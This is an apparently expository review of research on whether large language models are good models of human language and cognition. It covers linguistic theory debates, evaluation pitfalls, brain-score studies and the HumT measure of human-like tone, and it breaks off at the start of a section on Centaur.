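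*The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* makes a different criticism, which applies to Katzir as well as Piantadosi. It borrows a distinction from biology. A robin's wings share an origin with a blackbird's, while a bat's evolved separately for the same purpose. A language model is even more distantly related to the human mind because people designed it, so using one to understand human language is like studying a hot-air balloon to learn how animals fly.

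In the manuscript, three researchers who disagree about how much grammar is innate agree that the performance of language models can't settle the question. Children get far fewer words than models do, but they also get gestures, intonation and a shared situation, while models get only text. A model may need more words because it lacks this other information. Katzir infers from the models' failures that children must have suitable biases, so he needs to rule out this explanation. He replies that he knows of no reason why anything outside language would help a child learn Ross's rule. That seems right, though less obviously so for intonation, which is part of spoken language and can mark where phrases begin and end.

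Tom McCoy's commentary on Futrell and Mahowald suggests another approach, in which a network acquires a linguistic theory's biases through training. McCoy and others trained a network on many invented languages that fit a particular theory of syllables. It could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, whereas an ordinary network needed 20,000. So a neural network can have the kind of bias that Katzir thinks children have. Katzir anticipated such work and objects only to calling it a success for language models as theories, because linguists supplied the theory.

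### Models as stand-ins for a theory

In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), Ziv, Lan and colleagues, including Katzir, consider a less ambitious use of language models. Even if no model is a good theory of human language, its performance might indicate how well another theory would do, one that assumes fewer built-in biases toward human languages than Chomsky's tradition does.

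They complain that researchers who reason this way rarely say which theory they mean, so they sketch one themselves. It allows a broad class of grammars that group words into phrases, and it has a parser with little working memory, which would explain why people struggle with the mouse, the cat and the dog. The learner picks the grammar that minimizes

length of the grammar + length of the data when encoded with that grammar

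A grammar that listed every sentence a child had heard would be enormously long, while one that allowed any string of words would be short but would encode the data inefficiently. The best grammar falls between these two and can cover sentences the child has never heard.

It is very hard to work out what such a learner would acquire from a real corpus, but a language model could help. If a model with few biases learns a rule from a realistic corpus, the corpus probably contains enough information for the theory's learner too. If the model fails, that may be evidence against the theory.

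The tests used models trained on from 8.6 million tokens, or about ten months of a child's experience, to 9 trillion, or about 821,000 years. One test of Ross's rule began "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and Mary loved". The next word can be "yesterday" but not "Ann". All four models in this test usually gave "Ann" the higher probability. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because "loved" normally has an object after it, which makes "Ann" more probable. A fairer test would measure how much less probable "Ann" is in the question than in an ordinary statement.

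Another test avoids this problem by comparing the same word in two contexts. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" and reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?", so a model that matches them should find "loves" less likely after "that". Across eight models, accuracy was around chance. Ziv and colleagues conclude that language models currently do not support theories with weaker biases.

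Inferences from a model's failure are shakier than inferences from its success. If a model learns a rule from a corpus, then at least one kind of learner can learn it from that corpus, but a failure may be due to features of the model that the theory doesn't share, such as how the network stores phrases. The proxy approach is therefore most useful to people who think that little is innate, provided they can build models that succeed.

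### Neither people nor models are general learners

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, doubt that even a success would mean much. No learner is a blank slate, though people often treat a language model as one and conclude that whatever it learns must have been in the data. A learner that has heard "the dog barks" and "the cat sleeps" has to guess whether "the dog sleeps" is also English, and its biases determine the guess. Without any biases, it could at best repeat its training data.

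Today's models are not a random choice of learner either. Chemla and Nefdt describe two ways in which they are optimized. Training adjusts a network to predict text, and developers try out many designs, keep those that do well on benchmarks and modify them further, which works rather like natural selection. A benchmark that began as an independent test gradually becomes a goal. For example, BabyLM's organizers use one year's winner as the next year's baseline where they can.

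If a transformer learns English grammar, we can't conclude that children need no special bias for language, because engineers selected transformers partly for their ability to learn language. A fair test would pick learners at random from those without such a bias and check whether they learn as people do from the same input. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

Their argument is strongest against broad claims about innateness. It is less clear how much the selection has tailored the networks to grammar in particular. Designs closely related to the language transformer also work well on images, which suggests that some of the biases are fairly general. Chemla and Nefdt reply that a large network could contain separate parts for separate tasks, so a single network's success at both isn't evidence that it does them in the same way. That is possible, but they would need evidence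 that the networks are divided like this.

### Marr's levels and the aliens

Much of the 2026 exchange over Futrell and Mahowald's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* depends on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982. He separated three levels at which one can explain a system:

- The computational level covers what problem the system solves. A cash register adds up prices.
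- The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses. The register might add in decimal, carrying digits, or in binary.
- The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or a chip.

Two cash registers can agree on every total and still differ at both of the lower levels, in their procedures and their hardware. Likewise, a match between a language model's output and people's behavior is evidence about the computational level. Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips argue that psycholinguists also want to know the steps by which people understand a sentence. They compare surprisal theory to 1960s attempts to predict a sentence's difficulty from the number of grammatical transformations it required. Those attempts produced some lasting results but are now mainly a cautionary tale. Surprisal is a far better measure, but it is a general score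 of difficulty and misses some finer effects, such as what happens when a sentence reverses who did what to whom.

Resnik goes further and doubts that language models are good models of people at any of the three levels. He imagines two aliens who evolved in another galaxy. Within a year of arriving on Earth, they have read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists. They let scientists examine their brains, and Resnik asks why anyone would expect to find the mechanisms of the human mind there. Sharks and dolphins both hunt fish, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He doesn't object to using language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is, because this doesn't require claiming that they think like us.

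Futrell and Mahowald reply that they would gladly do "cognitive xenobiology". They expect more convergence than Resnik does, because hard problems may have few good solutions. Artificial networks for vision have developed striking similarities to the visual system, and recent work has found unexpected links between the transformer's design and theories of human working memory. Resnik thinks such convergence is unlikely for language because it breaks down into very different subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald answer that people seem to process sounds, grammar and meaning together. They also say that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from studying sharks, even if the mechanisms turned out to be different.

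Futrell and Mahowald accept that convergence may not happen and that researchers must say which level they are explaining. So nobody in this part of the debate defends inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like output. The two sides still disagree about how likely a shared mechanism is, which a thought experiment can't settle.

The reply about sharks also changes the subject slightly. Dolphin scientists could compare sharks with dolphins to find out which features of dolphin hunting aren't necessary. That would make sharks well worth studying, but it wouldn't make them a model of dolphins. Resnik could accept all of this and still object to calling language models "model systems" for human language.

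Millière's commentary describes how one could test whether a model uses a particular algorithm. Suppose researchers think a model stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They run it on one sentence with "key" and one with "keys", then copy the relevant part of its internal state from the second run into the first. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and similar swaps work across many sentences, that is good evidence that it uses the stored number to choose the verb. Such swaps can establish what the model does, but researchers can't make them between human readers, so evidence about how people choose the verb still has to come from reading times, errors and brain recordings.

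### Does a human standard penalize success?

The main objection to putting human cognition first is that it penalizes systems that outperform people or match them by other means. Katzir accepts that GPT-4 generally handles sentences like the one about the mouse, which most people find very hard. That makes it a worse model of human reading, but it would be odd to say that it is therefore worse at English.

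The answer depends partly on whether "human cognition" means competence, what speakers know about their language, or performance, how they use it. A system that always correctly parses the sentences people get lost in matches speakers' competence better than any person's behavior does. It fails only as an account of why people get lost. Similarly, a hot-air balloon is no worse as an aircraft for lacking wings, unless someone offers it as an explanation of how birds fly.

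That reply protects the third argument, about theories of the mind, but makes the first look too broad. Resnik assumes that the aliens converse brilliantly, and few people would say that they haven't mastered English because their brains work differently. Saying so would come close to what critics call anthropocentric bias. If the aliens can master English without a human mind, mastery can't consist of likeness to one.

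English speakers still have a special authority over what counts as English. An alien who insisted that "a glass of water cold" was correct English would be wrong, however intelligent it was, because correctness depends on how English speakers use and judge their language. But their authority doesn't extend to how fast a system must read, which mistakes it must make or how it must work inside.

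## What goes wrong when models are tested like people?

Experiments designed for people rely on facts about people that researchers rarely need to state. Volunteers follow simple instructions, forget most of a long list and read words, not tokens. Language models may differ in all these ways. If a model scores differently from people, the cause may be the test rather than the ability it was meant to measure, and a matching score can be just as misleading.

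### Unequal conditions

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and others reported that people beat language models at choosing verbs in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a flaw that Andrew Lampinen found in this comparison. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had attempted.

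Millière and Rathkopf use "anthropocentric bias" to mean holding models to human standards without good reason. They distinguish two neglected forms. The first, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something unrelated may have caused it. Psychologists readily accept that a nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the material, but researchers seldom make this allowance for models. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it matches human performance by a different method.

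A model can fail a test for several unrelated reasons. The task may require an extra skill, as when a researcher asks the model outright whether a sentence is grammatical. The model may also have too little computation. Huginn, an experimental model, can repeat its internal steps before answering. In one test, it had to fill in the blank in a passage about someone making lamps from glow sticks, who needs larger jars because the "___" were too big. After a few steps the model ranked "jars" higher, and after more steps it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher. Memorized answers can also interfere. A small network trained on clock-style arithmetic had learned a general method but kept failing on new problems until it lost the answers it had memorized.

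This defense could excuse almost any failure. Taylor Webb and others found that models matched or beat people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse with a rearranged alphabet, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the rearranged puzzles require counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. People may disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy, but an experimenter can supply the missing help, as Lampinen did, and see whether the model still fails.

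To explain mechanistic chauvinism, Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that adds by a general method people don't use. This network would be a poor theory of how people add, but it can still add, unlike a network with a giant table of memorized sums. They accept that researchers must start from human abilities when deciding what to look for, and object only to making those abilities a requirement. This fits McCoy and colleagues' advice to describe a model in its own terms before comparing it with people.

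### Conclusions that go beyond the test

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, warn of three mistakes:

- **Unlicensed generalization:** treating success on one task as evidence of the wider ability it would indicate in a person.
- **The human-like paradox:** calling a model human-like without comparable data from people.
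- **Double standards:** giving people and models different tasks, or scoring them differently.

They illustrate the first with a clock, which can show the right time once even if it has stopped. The same caution applies to failures. They complain that critics took their finding about one kind of grammar judgment as a claim that models are bad at language.

Their remedy for double standards is less convincing. They took 13 models' probabilities for single sentences and looked for the surprisal cutoff that best separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This treats models more like the people who judged sentences one at a time. Even the best cutoff was right only 55% to 61% of the time. But Hu and colleagues' theory predicts that even a perfect model of English would do badly on this test, so giving people and models the same format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

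Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, defend using language models to predict human behavior but list many ways to go wrong. Researchers may rely on a remote link between what a model computes and what people do, or forget that a model trained on millions of writers may not resemble any one of them. They usually test one ability at a time and ignore how abilities are related in people. They also tend to test only the finished model, although a theory of development should match children as they develop. If a model seems to develop like a child, the order of its training text may be the reason.

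A dispute about reasoning models shows how a correlation can mislead. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and others found that the number of tokens these models write while reasoning predicts how long people take on the same problems. They concluded that thinking takes similar effort for both. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues tested this by changing how much one model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote before answering. On five of six tasks its accuracy hardly changed, even when it wrote no reasoning. It also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit ones, which take people longer.

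The letter suggests that models write more on hard problems because their training examples were longer for such problems. If so, token counts could still predict people's response times, but they would be poor evidence that people and models reason alike. The letter also mentions that Centaur, a model built to predict human behavior across many experiments, could repeat 256 digits perfectly, which no ordinary person can do.

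### The same effect with different errors

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In one task, the 2-back, participants see a series of letters and say whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some non-matching letters are lures, which appeared recently but not two places earlier.

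Both people and models said "match" more often to lures than to other non-matching letters. But the models could barely tell real matches from lures, and they said "match" to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who looked only for the lure effect would conclude that the models behaved like people.

The table gives some of the other averages.

| Measure | People | Models |
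|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy when a color word conflicts with the color to be named (Stroop task) | 5 points | 37 points |
| Words recalled from a list of 16 at the first attempt | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Accuracy on two-choice general knowledge questions | 72% | 66% |
| Average stated confidence on those questions | 79% | 86% |

Some of these differences come from the adaptation. The word list stayed in the model's context, so the model could copy it, while people had to remember it. No people took the text versions, so we can't tell how much the format matters. 51 of the models had to answer immediately. The three that could reason first were the only ones to beat people at telling matches from lures, so limited computation may explain much of the poor performance.

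Larger models weren't reliably more humanlike. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters that answered directly, the Stroop gap shrank to about 4 points, but the excess of false alarms on the 2-back remained. The models' scores also didn't correlate across tests the way people's do. Scores on digit span and n-back, which are both supposed to test working memory, had a correlation of 0.32 among people but only 0.08 among models.

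In another task, models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Most of them always made the same bet, mostly because they preferred its label. Gemma 3 27B, for example, was right 87% of the time but always bet low, which looks like a severe lack of confidence. Hou and colleagues showed the effect of labels by calling the bets A and B and then swapping the letters. Of 51 models, 30 nearly always chose the same letter, and only seven usually chose the same amount.

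Models' stated confidence was misleading too, because it mostly lacked the information about accuracy that their probabilities contained. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one about 71% of the time, compared with 57% for models. When Hou and colleagues instead used the probability a model gave its chosen answer, the figure rose to 76% in the 41 models where they could measure it well.

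### The wrong measure

In a cloze task, people fill in a missing word. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) compared the answers of several small models with human answers to 3,085 English sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". GPT-2's top five were "bee", "swarm", "hive", "black" and "bad".

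Most of the models gave people's answers far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. Pythia-160M ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time. Larger models did better, but the improvement slowed above 410 million parameters.

The comparison was a little unfair to the models. The volunteers had to end the sentence, while GPT-2 only had to predict the next token, and "black" is a reasonable start to "black bear". RoBERTa, which fills blanks using the text on both sides, gave only nouns for this sentence. The human figures for rare answers are also unreliable, because there were only about 100 volunteers per sentence.

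These problems don't explain the whole gap. Jacobs and colleagues also checked whether models ranked only the words people had given in the same order as people did. Even for the largest models, the rank correlation stayed below 0.5. But the largest had just 2.8 billion parameters, so we can't infer much from this result about the best models of 2026.

A further problem is that models predict tokens, which may be only parts of words. Pythia-2.8B's top five for the bee sentence included "h" and "was". These may be the beginnings of "hornet" and "wasp", but "was" could also be the verb. Jacobs and colleagues scored only the first token of each human answer, which they say made little difference because most answers were single tokens. In general, though, a first token's probability combines those of all the words that start with it.

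Multiplying the probabilities of all a word's tokens is better but still slightly wrong for many models. Their tokenizers attach each space to the word after it, so nothing marks the end of a word until the next token arrives. The correct formula is

p(word) = p(its tokens) × p(the word ends there, given those tokens)

with everything conditional on the earlier text. Suppose a model gives the tokens for "wasp" a probability of 4%, and continues with "s" a quarter of the time. The probability of "wasp" is then 3% and that of "wasps" at most 1%. Without the second factor, "wasp" gets 4%, and the model seems to give the two words 5% between them when it really gives them 4%. The missing factor adds about 0.4 bits to the surprisal of whatever follows "wasp". In a reading study, this would assign part of the predicted delay to the wrong word.

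Shah and Varma raise a related problem for studies that compare a model's internal representations of words. Some models split "Nine" into "N" and "ine", so the researcher has to decide which piece or combination of pieces corresponds to the word a person sees.

### Tests that every model passes

A test can't show which model is most like people if all the models give the same answers. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. With random pairs of Reddit sentences, nine models ranging from a bigram model to GPT-2 mostly agreed with one another and predicted people's choices about equally well.

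The researchers then searched for controversial pairs, on which two models disagreed strongly. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave the second a much higher probability, while another model, ELECTRA, scored the first higher. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. On pairs like these, the models differed clearly in how closely they matched people's choices. GPT-2 and RoBERTa were closest, and the bigram model was furthest away.

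GPT-2's mistake may be a correct prediction of what people write on the web pages it trained on. Those pages were linked from Reddit, and Roche is a character in a series of video games. Other errors are harder to defend. When the researchers changed sentences word by word to make models disagree, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant".

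*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes a check on the usual way of comparing models with people, using models of vision. The researchers fitted 20 models to 4.5 million human judgments, then used each fitted model to generate artificial answers. When they ran the usual comparison on those answers, the best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated them.

### Disagreement among people

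Even a perfect model can't predict every person's answer, because people disagree. Suppose everyone agrees on one sentence pair, 80% agree on a second and 60% on a third. A model that always picks the majority answer will be right 80% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing who is answering. This limit is called the noise ceiling. A score of 76% on these pairs looks mediocre by itself but is close to the ceiling.

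Golan and colleagues estimated the ceiling on how well a model could match people's answers by predicting each person's answers from those of the others. On the controversial sentence pairs they had altered word by word, GPT-2 was the only model whose shortfall wasn't statistically significant. But the ceiling applies only to a particular set of questions. When the researchers paired a natural sentence with an altered version to which a model assigned at least as high a probability, people usually chose the natural one, and every model predicted their choices worse than chance.

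Calling disagreement between people "noise" can also be misleading. If fans of a video game consistently choose one sentence and everyone else chooses the other, their disagreement reflects a real difference in knowledge. A model given information about who was answering could exceed a ceiling based on the average person.

### Few languages and few sentences

Most comparisons of this kind use English. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested Turkish, where a phrase like "who ran away from reporters" comes before the nouns it might describe. In a sentence about the bodyguard of a fashion model, the phrase could describe either the bodyguard (the main noun) or the fashion model, but a fashion model is more likely to run from reporters. In other sentences, the main noun was the more plausible choice. The table shows how often 86 Turkish speakers and three language models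 chose the main noun.

| | Main noun less plausible | Main noun more plausible | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Turkish version | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 90% | 70% | −20 |

People clearly used what they knew about the world, and the models apparently didn't, or did so in the wrong direction. But the evidence about the models is limited. Karakaş tested two of them on 40 sentences and Qwen3, the strongest, on only 20. With ten sentences per condition, even a shift as large as the human one, from three to seven choices of the main noun, would not have been statistically significant by the test he used (p ≈ 0.18). Qwen3 did show a significant effect in the wrong direction on a finer measure. Karakaş notes that he left out the strongest models for Turkish.

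The models were also given a different task. People answered a question about who ran away, while Karakaş compared the models' average log-probability per token for two continuations, one for each reading. Like perplexity, that average depends on how the tokenizer splits words, so a less probable continuation can get a higher average if it has more tokens. This matters more in Turkish than in English because Turkish builds words from long chains of suffixes, which tokenizers often split in odd places.

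### Leaked experiments

Models may have been trained on the experiments that researchers use to test them. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their materials, and they didn't check. An answer key in the training data would make a model more accurate, and therefore less human-like on tasks that people find hard. A report of the results could instead make it more human-like, because it would describe the errors people make.

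Failure is therefore usually safer evidence than success. *CogBattery* used published stories in which a character doesn't know that an object has moved, and asked where the character would look. People were right 98% of the time and the models 77%, so leakage hadn't given the models all the answers. If the models had scored 98%, it would have been hard to tell whether leakage or ability was responsible. Shah and Varma recommend testing the same ability with several experiments. Newly written materials also help. Most of the sentences Golan and colleagues generated, for example, had probably never appeared anywhere before.

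### Brain scores

Some researchers compare models with brain recordings. A model's brain score measures how well its internal activity predicts a person's brain activity. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses a typical procedure:

1. Seven people listen to stories in a scanner that tracks blood flow in thousands of small regions of the brain, called voxels.
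2. The researchers run the same stories through a model and record its internal activations at each word. They add copies delayed by about two to eight seconds, because blood flow lags behind brain activity.
3. For each voxel, a regression learns from nine stories to predict blood flow from the activations.
4. The regression then predicts blood flow for a story it has not seen. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the measured values.

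The regression needs care because there may be more activations than measurements. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 activations, while one widely used experiment has 243 scans. With so many weights to choose, a regression can fit the training data perfectly and predict nothing new. Researchers therefore usually choose the weights that minimize

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

where a larger λ keeps the weights smaller.

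In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and others scored 43 models on how well they predicted brain responses in three datasets. GPT-2 XL did best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one of them. This figure is relative to a noise ceiling, so if 90% of the variation in a voxel were noise, a model would need to explain only the other 10% to score 100%. The researchers also found that models with better next-word prediction had higher brain scores, which would be important evidence that fit to text and likeness to people improve together.

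Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalyzed the same three datasets and found that this result depended on the earlier study having assigned individual scans to the training and test sets at random. A voxel may happen to be more active throughout one passage than another. If three of a passage's four sentences are in the training set, a regression can then predict the response to the fourth from the responses to the other three, without using any information about the fourth sentence's content.

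A baseline that used only which scans were close together in the same passage, sentence or story shows how much this matters. With the random split, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, the baseline's score fell to zero, as it should, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. Among models that use context, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores was no longer significant.

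Simple features also explained most of what remained. Hadidi and colleagues measured the overlap as

share explained = 1 − (score with both − score with simple features) ÷ score with GPT-2 XL

For example, if the simple features score 0.09, GPT-2 XL scores 0.08 and both together score 0.10, GPT-2 XL adds only 0.01 to what the simple features score alone. The simple features then account for 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.08, or 87.5%, of GPT-2 XL's score. The features tested were word or sentence position and word rate, plus fixed representations of word meaning in one dataset. They accounted for over 80% of GPT-2 XL's score in two datasets and nearly all of it in the third.

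Position and word rate also accounted for almost all of an untrained GPT-2 XL's score, which some researchers had taken as a sign that the transformer's design is brain-like. An earlier paper, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), explains how an untrained network can encode a sentence's length. Its activations are slightly positive on average, so when researchers add them up over a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals.

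A score that simple features can explain may still reflect language processing. In one of the datasets, activity in many brain areas rises during a sentence as readers build up its meaning. A word's position in the sentence predicts that rise, but a good theory of comprehension would predict it too.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed a 2025 preprint of the reanalysis in *Open reviews* (2025). He calls the criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct" but worries that people will apply it to the whole field. Many studies had already held out continuous stretches of data or whole stories. Some of them, including one that recorded about 100 people with each of two methods, also found that better text predictors had higher brain scores. He adds that the three reanalyzed datasets are small and that two of them use rather artificial materials.

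Hadidi and colleagues' published paper limits its conclusions to those three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other data, only one used the random split. They describe the wider evidence for a link with next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. The link may well be real, even though the study most often cited for it is poor evidence.

Other evidence supports comparing models with brains. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and brains survived several statistical checks and were specific to models trained on human language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, researchers trained some models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, and these models lost some of their competence in tests covering over 200 language tasks. Changing the models in this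 way gives better evidence than a correlation, though the extra training may have damaged them in ways unrelated to the brain.

A good brain score doesn't establish that a model processes language as people do. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that researchers should compare that score with the scores of irrelevant features and with how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models with brain recordings in three languages and found that the scores depended on the languages in a model's training data rather than on the structural type of the language. A low score for Chinese, for example, may therefore mean only that the model was trained on too little Chinese.

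### A checklist for comparing models with people

- Give people and models the same instructions, examples and practice. If you change a task for models, have people do the new version too.
- When a model fails, remove possible obstacles one at a time. Let it reason first, swap the answer labels, or read its probabilities directly.
- Compare error rates in every condition, as well as the direction of the effect.
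- Say how you turned token probabilities into word or sentence scores, and check whether another reasonable method changes the result.
- Include questions on which the models disagree, and enough of them to detect an effect as large as the human one.
- Use new materials where you can, and repeat the test in another language before making claims about language in general.
- Report how well people's answers predict one another's.
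- With brain recordings, hold out whole passages or stories, and find out how much position, length and word rate explain.
- If you think a shared process explains a match, change that process in the model and see whether its behavior changes as your explanation predicts.

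## Does the answer depend on what the model is for?

The answer mostly depends on what the model is for. People use language models to write software, to study Italian, to explain how reading works and to replace volunteers in experiments, and a fault that ruins a model for one of these uses can be harmless in another. But a purpose must be quite specific to determine a single test, and many models serve several purposes at once.

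### Products and research models

Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, proposes building two kinds of language model, each with its own data and evaluation. Models built as products would be heavily curated, and nobody would expect them to sound like a person. Models for studying language would train on natural text with as little filtering and translation as possible, even if that left them small and commercially useless.

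Her evidence comes from Italian. Several models described as Italian, including Camoscio and Anita, are versions of Meta's Llama. Only about 0.11% of the training text for Llama 2, one model in that family, was Italian. Developers then tuned these models largely on instructions machine-translated from English, including one with an anagram that is no longer an anagram in Italian.

Many of the tests are translations too. In English, one question in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, is what your hallux is, and the answer is "big toe". Italian uses "alluce" for both, so in the Italian version the question is what your "alluce" is, and "alluce" is one of the possible answers. A model could do well on such questions without knowing much Italian. Nissim chose her examples because they are funny, and she says most of the translated instructions are usable, so her examples don't show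 how common the problem is. But when the training data and the test are translated in the same way, the test is unlikely to reveal the translation errors.

She offers the proposal as a starting point for discussion and says she isn't "fully convinced" by it. Two categories are also too few for choosing an evaluation. As she notes, BabyLM is more about how people learn language than about language as a social phenomenon, and those two research aims need different tests. The table separates four uses. The "first" evaluation here is the one that should decide between two models when their scores conflict, which is only one of the three senses of "primary".

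| Use | Evaluation that should come first |
|---|---|
| Deployed assistant | Success at users' tasks |
| Model of a language variety | Fit to text that its speakers wrote |
| Theory of human reading or learning | Fit to the human data the theory is meant to explain |
| Stand-in for participants in experiments | Likeness of the answers it generates to people's answers |

### Assistants

Likeness to people matters for an assistant only when it helps with the task. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug's dose, for example, needs the correct dose, whether or not a typical person would know it.

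Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on assumptions borrowed from human psychology. They examine five:

- Human-like methods are the best way to train a model.
- A model has to reason about human values to be safe and helpful.
- Researchers should measure a model's abilities as they would measure a person's.
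- Human-like behavior in a model deserves human-like judgments about its intentions.
- Conversation with a model works like conversation between people.

The third assumption matters most here. Like McCoy and colleagues, Ibrahim and Cheng recommend tests based on how models learn. They also want tests of people and models working together, which are closer to what an assistant is for. They call their position "both-and". They would keep human comparisons, which they credit with useful ideas such as having models reason step by step.

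To show how common such thinking is, they used a small language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" where an abstract mentions a system or model. Among computer science abstracts with such a mention, the share with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on large language models, it reached 48%. These figures describe how researchers write and are only indirect evidence that the assumptions have misled research.

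Users may not want assistants to sound human either. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured the tone of a reply with GPT-2, using

HumT = log { [p("He said" + reply) + p("She said" + reply)] ÷ p("It said" + reply) }

The measure gives "Hello!" a positive score and computer code a negative one. Researchers applied it to over 400,000 examples, including pairs of replies where someone had picked the better one. In all five collections of such pairs, the preferred replies sounded less human on average. The largest gap was in PRISM, which has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. In that collection, the ratio inside the logarithm was about 4% lower for preferred replies. For greetings, the ratio was 3% higher for preferred replies, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

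These gaps are small, and preferred replies may differ in other ways, such as getting to the point sooner. Cheng and colleagues therefore tuned Llama 3 to sound less human and had people compare its replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the tuned model for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, but the difference was not significant. Even that small lead is hard to attribute to tone, because the tuning used pairs in which the less human reply was also the one users had preferred. The results are decent evidence that an assistant can sound less human without annoying people, but weaker evidence that people dislike a human tone.

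Cheng and colleagues also worry that a human tone encourages people to trust a model too much. HumT had a correlation of 0.87 with a measure of social closeness, 0.45 with warmth and −0.80 with high status. But they computed those measures from GPT-2 in much the same way as HumT, and did not measure whether anyone trusted the replies more. HumT also covers only tone, so a reply that sounds impersonal could still contain the same mistake a person would make.

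Nissim goes further and suggests that products should write in a recognizably artificial language. This would suit answers about drug doses, but a user who wants help with a letter of condolence needs Italian that sounds natural. Sounding natural is part of that task, so task success still comes first.

### Models of a language variety

GePpeTto, a small model from 2020, is a good example of the second use. Its developers, including Nissim, trained it from scratch on Italian Wikipedia and web pages. They measured its perplexity on several kinds of Italian text. They also asked native speakers how natural its sentence continuations sounded compared with those written by people and by a simpler model. The speakers found its writing sometimes awkward but recognizably Italian.

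Perplexity and human ratings are both needed. A model that always produced the same flawless sentence would get high ratings but be a terrible model of Italian, while perplexity can miss bad writing in the model's own output. If the two conflict, fit to text should usually take priority, because a model of a language variety is supposed to match how often that variety's speakers use each form. A rater from Milan may find a Sicilian expression unnatural even though Sicilians use it every day.

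The test text has to come from speakers of the variety. A model tuned on translations could easily beat a native model on translated news and lose to it on news written in Italian. Developers of later Italian models mostly tested summarization and question answering instead of fluency. Those scores can show that a model is useful to Italians but are poor evidence that it represents Italian.

### Theories of reading and learning

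For a theory of reading or learning, the human data that the theory is about should come first. Shah and colleagues divide such a comparison into four stages:

1. Adapt the experiment so that the model and the people do equivalent tasks.
2. State how the model's output corresponds to the human measurement.
3. Compare the two, especially on the conditions that the experiment was designed to contrast.
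4. Compare several models, or altered versions of one model, to find out which features the match depends on.

The third stage matters because a model can fit well overall and still fail on the cases the theory is meant to explain. For example, a theory of how people recover from misreadings has to predict the delays that garden-path sentences cause, however well it does on ordinary prose, and a theory of learning has to match children as they develop.

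A match begins to explain something at the fourth stage. One successful model shows only that a system of that kind can produce the behavior. Researchers learn more by changing one feature at a time, as in the studies that tested whether restricting a model's memory made it fit readers better.

### Centaur

A psychologist might use a language model as a stand-in for human participants, to try out an experiment before paying volunteers. The model only needs to respond as the volunteers would and doesn't have to explain anything.

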